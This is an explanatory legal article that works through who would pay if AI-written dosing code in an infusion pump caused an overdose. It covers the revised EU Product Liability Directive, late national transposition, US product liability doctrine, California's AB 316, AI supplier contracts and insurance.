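The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly includes software in its definition of a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, but the old law covers only those sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which became official in May 2026.

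Older pumps stay under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. An update that lets the pump calculate doses that a nurse used to calculate might do so if it creates a new hazard that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, but an update that only fixes a spelling mistake on the screen would not.

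If the pump went on sale in 2027, the patient has to prove that it was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. He does not have to show that anyone was careless or find out who wrote the code.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its foreseeable use, how it works with other products and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, people may expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. The recitals also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the pump's manual about checking the dose after each cartridge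 would not protect the maker from liability.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Companies cannot claim under this law, and neither can people who have only lost money. The shop that showed products as sold out for months would have to rely on its contracts or on national law, even if the same agent had made the same kind of mistake.

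The pump maker's best-known defence is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what this company knew, so a published warning about the chip reader would probably defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it. In a negligence claim, a developer could argue that she could not reasonably have been expected to read the warning.

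Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update and the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that can send updates to the pump counts as controlling it. But a court could reduce the patient's compensation if he ignored an update that would have fixed the fault.

The patient can also claim from the software company as the manufacturer of a defective component. He can demand the full €2 million from either company, and the companies then settle how much each pays. If the pump maker is outside the EU, he can sue the importer as well.

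If volunteers had instead written the dosing software and released it free of charge as open source, the injured person could not use the directive against them, because it does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a pump maker that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in it. The exception does not cover companies that charge for open-source software, or that supply it in exchange for personal data they use for purposes other than improving it.

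### Evidence and presumptions

A patient cannot see how a pump calculates a dose, and an expert who examined one might need months to find the faulty line of code. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may also have to explain technical material clearly and compile new documents. Judges must limit these orders to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

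The patient still has the burden of proof, but in several situations the court must presume part of his case unless the defendant disproves it.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
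| The pump was defective, and this kind of defect typically causes this kind of damage | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, causation or both |

The pump's record of how much it delivered could be enough for the patient to win without anyone reading the dosing code. Five times the prescribed dose in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction, and an overdose of a strong painkiller typically causes breathing problems. The European Parliament and Council also intended courts to presume a defect if the law required the pump to keep such a record and it didn't.

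A 10% error would be much harder to prove, since a patient can get worse for many reasons. The patient could then rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, but would still have to show that a defect was likely.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late with theirs. By August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that in Germany the new rules apply to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

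This delay could matter to an Austrian patient. Under settled EU law, a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so he could not rely on it directly against the pump maker. A court would interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might have a claim against the state for the delay. He could still bring a claim over an ordinary pump under the existing product liability law. The delay is worse for someone harmed by software sold on its own, because the 1985 law did not mention software.

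National laws will also differ in places. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that claimants may choose where to sue. Finland, for example, does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally does. Finland and Sweden also plan to use less demanding wording for cases that are hard to prove. Reed Smith suggests this wording may conflict with the directive.

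Europeans who sue in negligence get less help. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). A patient who accuses the AI supplier of carelessness must therefore rely on ordinary national rules.

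Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the liability proposal that the Commission withdrew. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates AI systems but does not give an injured person a right to compensation, so it does not replace the withdrawn proposal.

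The Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of digital products, has a similar limit. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and security holes that attackers are exploiting (European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026)). They must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited hole, or within a month for a serious incident. As adopted in 2024, the Act postpones most other duties until 11 December 2027 and excludes devices covered by the EU's medical device regulation.

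It would therefore probably not apply to the pump. It could apply to general-purpose software that the pump maker buys, and a breach of its security rules could help show that such software was defective. The overdose did not involve an attack.

### American law and the autonomous AI defence

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Anderson Kill distinguishes three kinds of defect: a product may be badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. The same faulty code runs in every pump, so the patient would most likely claim that the design was defective. Some courts would ask whether the pump was less safe than consumers expect, and others whether a safer design was worth its cost. A design that discards one reading would cost almost nothing extra, so he would have a good case under either test.

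The pump maker might have a defence unrelated to AI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most such claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review. Many infusion pumps reach the market through a less strict review because they are similar to existing devices, and federal law usually doesn't block claims over those pumps. The patient's chances could therefore depend more on how the FDA reviewed the pump than on who wrote its software.

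The software company could argue that its code, unlike the pump, is not a product. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. WSHB's *Algorithmic Harm and Generative AI* discusses one source of this reluctance, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the court held that the information in a mushroom guide was not a product. The comparison with a book is weak here because dosing software runs a pump directly, whereas a faulty guide harms only someone who reads and follows it.

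Courts have not agreed on whether apps count as products under liability law. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc notes that one online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another (Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). In July 2025, a federal court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether claims over digital apps fall under the state's product liability act (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025).

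Lawyers most often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought after the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. According to McGuireWoods, a federal court in Florida in 2025 treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a decision on the merits. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved, and Mondaq describes the product question as still open.

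The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars one narrow legal argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the pump case, this would apply to the developer, the software company and the AI supplier, but probably not to the pump maker, which only bought the finished software. Neither the developer nor the AI supplier, for example, could argue that the agent had written the code on its own.

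The law does not make anyone automatically liable, and the patient still has to prove every part of his claim. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The software company could therefore argue that the pump maker should have tested a cartridge change.

The California bill may have little practical effect, because the state's Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence it bars, that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. The committee cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, when he had to apply before it. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected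 the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved, but its exceptions address most of that concern.

Congress may go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it. The senators were mainly concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, so a new law might not cover an honest mistake in dosing code.

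### Whether the AI supplier would have to pay

In Europe, the company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer of software, so a coding assistant can be a defective product. However, the assistant is not part of the pump. It produced source code, and the recitals treat "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. The software company turned that code into a working component and sold it. The patient would therefore probably have to show that the assistant itself was unsafe, not just that it made a mistake on this occasion.

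He could argue that people are entitled to expect a tool sold for professional programming to look up a part's documentation before writing code that controls it. The supplier would answer that every model makes mistakes, and that professional users know this and test its code. No court has yet been able to apply the new directive to either argument.

Telling users to check the output does not always protect a supplier. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check for themselves. But Google published those summaries itself to the general public, whereas checking medical software is part of a software company's job.

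Pending American cases also differ from the pump case. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to reduce her medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In that case the supplier's output allegedly reached the patient directly, whereas the pump's dosing code passed through two companies that could have tested it, so its supplier has more people to blame. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in related court filings, according to the National Law Review. If a court agreed, strict product liability would normally not apply.

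Some scholars propose changing current liability law. In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (reprinted by Factkeepers, 2026), the law professor Deven Desai argues that strict liability would shift the risk of AI from society to the companies that profit from it. Duffourc argues that the usual test for a defect suits static objects better than products that behave, and proposes a new category of "risk management defects".

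Traynor's reasoning only partly supports making the supplier of a coding assistant pay. The supplier can correct a common mistake once for all its customers, which no pump maker can do. But it may not know whether a piece of code will end up in a pump or on a shop's website. The pump maker knows what an overdose would do, can test the finished device, and can buy insurance for that risk.

### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

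In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered certain business customers an indemnity (a promise to cover legal costs or losses) for copyright claims over what their models generate. This helps a customer if a programmer claims that an assistant copied her code, but it would not pay for the care of a patient harmed when generated code gets his dose wrong, because his claim is not about copyright.

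For faulty code, the software company would have to check whether other parts of its contract guarantee the quality of the output, exclude losses caused by relying on it, or cap what the supplier will pay. Business software contracts often limit the supplier's total liability to about a year's fees. If the software company pays €24,000 a year for its assistants under such a limit, it could recover at most 1.2% of the €2 million.

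These limits apply only between the companies. Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude what a liable company owes the injured person, so the pump maker cannot send the patient to its supplier instead. But contracts can decide which company finally bears the loss. For example, the pump maker may agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from a small software company for a defective component. The European Parliament and Council allowed this to support innovation by small firms.

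Whether he receives the money may depend on insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies for exclusions before the new rules apply. In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. An insurer might argue that such an exclusion applies to any injury traceable to generated code, while the pump maker would reply that an ordinary defect in a pump caused the injury. The outcome would depend on the exact wording.

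If the exclusion applied, the pump maker would still owe the €2 million but would have to pay it from other funds. A large company could probably do so. If a small one went bankrupt, the patient would have to seek compensation from another defendant or from a public scheme, if his country had one.

### Where the loss would fall

Under the new European rules, the pump maker would probably have to compensate the patient, because it sold him an unsafe device, he can easily identify the maker, and he doesn't have to explain how an agent works. The maker could then try to recover some or all of the money from the software company, unless it had waived that right. The AI supplier would probably pay little or nothing, and the developer nothing.

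In the United States, the pump maker is again the most likely to pay, unless federal approval protects it. If it does, the patient would have to rely on claims against the two companies behind the code, where the law is least certain, and he might bear much of the loss himself.

Records of how the companies made the software could change these results.

| Record | What it might show | Probable effect |
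|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the agent's log | The agent opened the warning about old readings and ignored it | Strengthens a claim against the AI supplier, but also shows that the warning was easy to find |
| Instructions to the software company | The pump maker insisted on using the first reading | The software company may escape liability, because the defect came from those instructions |
| Review history | The reviewer approved 900 lines after 40 seconds | Strengthens a negligence claim against the pump maker |
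| Test results | A cartridge change on a real pump worked correctly | Weakens a negligence claim, and may point to a faulty chip reader |

A record of careful work is no defence to a claim under the European directive, so a pump maker with perfect reviews would still owe the patient €2 million if the pump was defective. The reviews could help it recover the money from the software company, and they would matter a great deal in an American negligence case. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

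Records can also be used against the company that keeps them. A log in which the developer told the agent to skip the hardware tests would be strong evidence for the patient, and a court could order its disclosure. A company might conclude that it is safer not to keep prompts, but it would then find it harder to rebut a presumption or prove that somebody else was at fault. It would also need to keep any records it does save for a long time, because a European patient can bring a claim up to ten years after the pump went on sale, or up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear.
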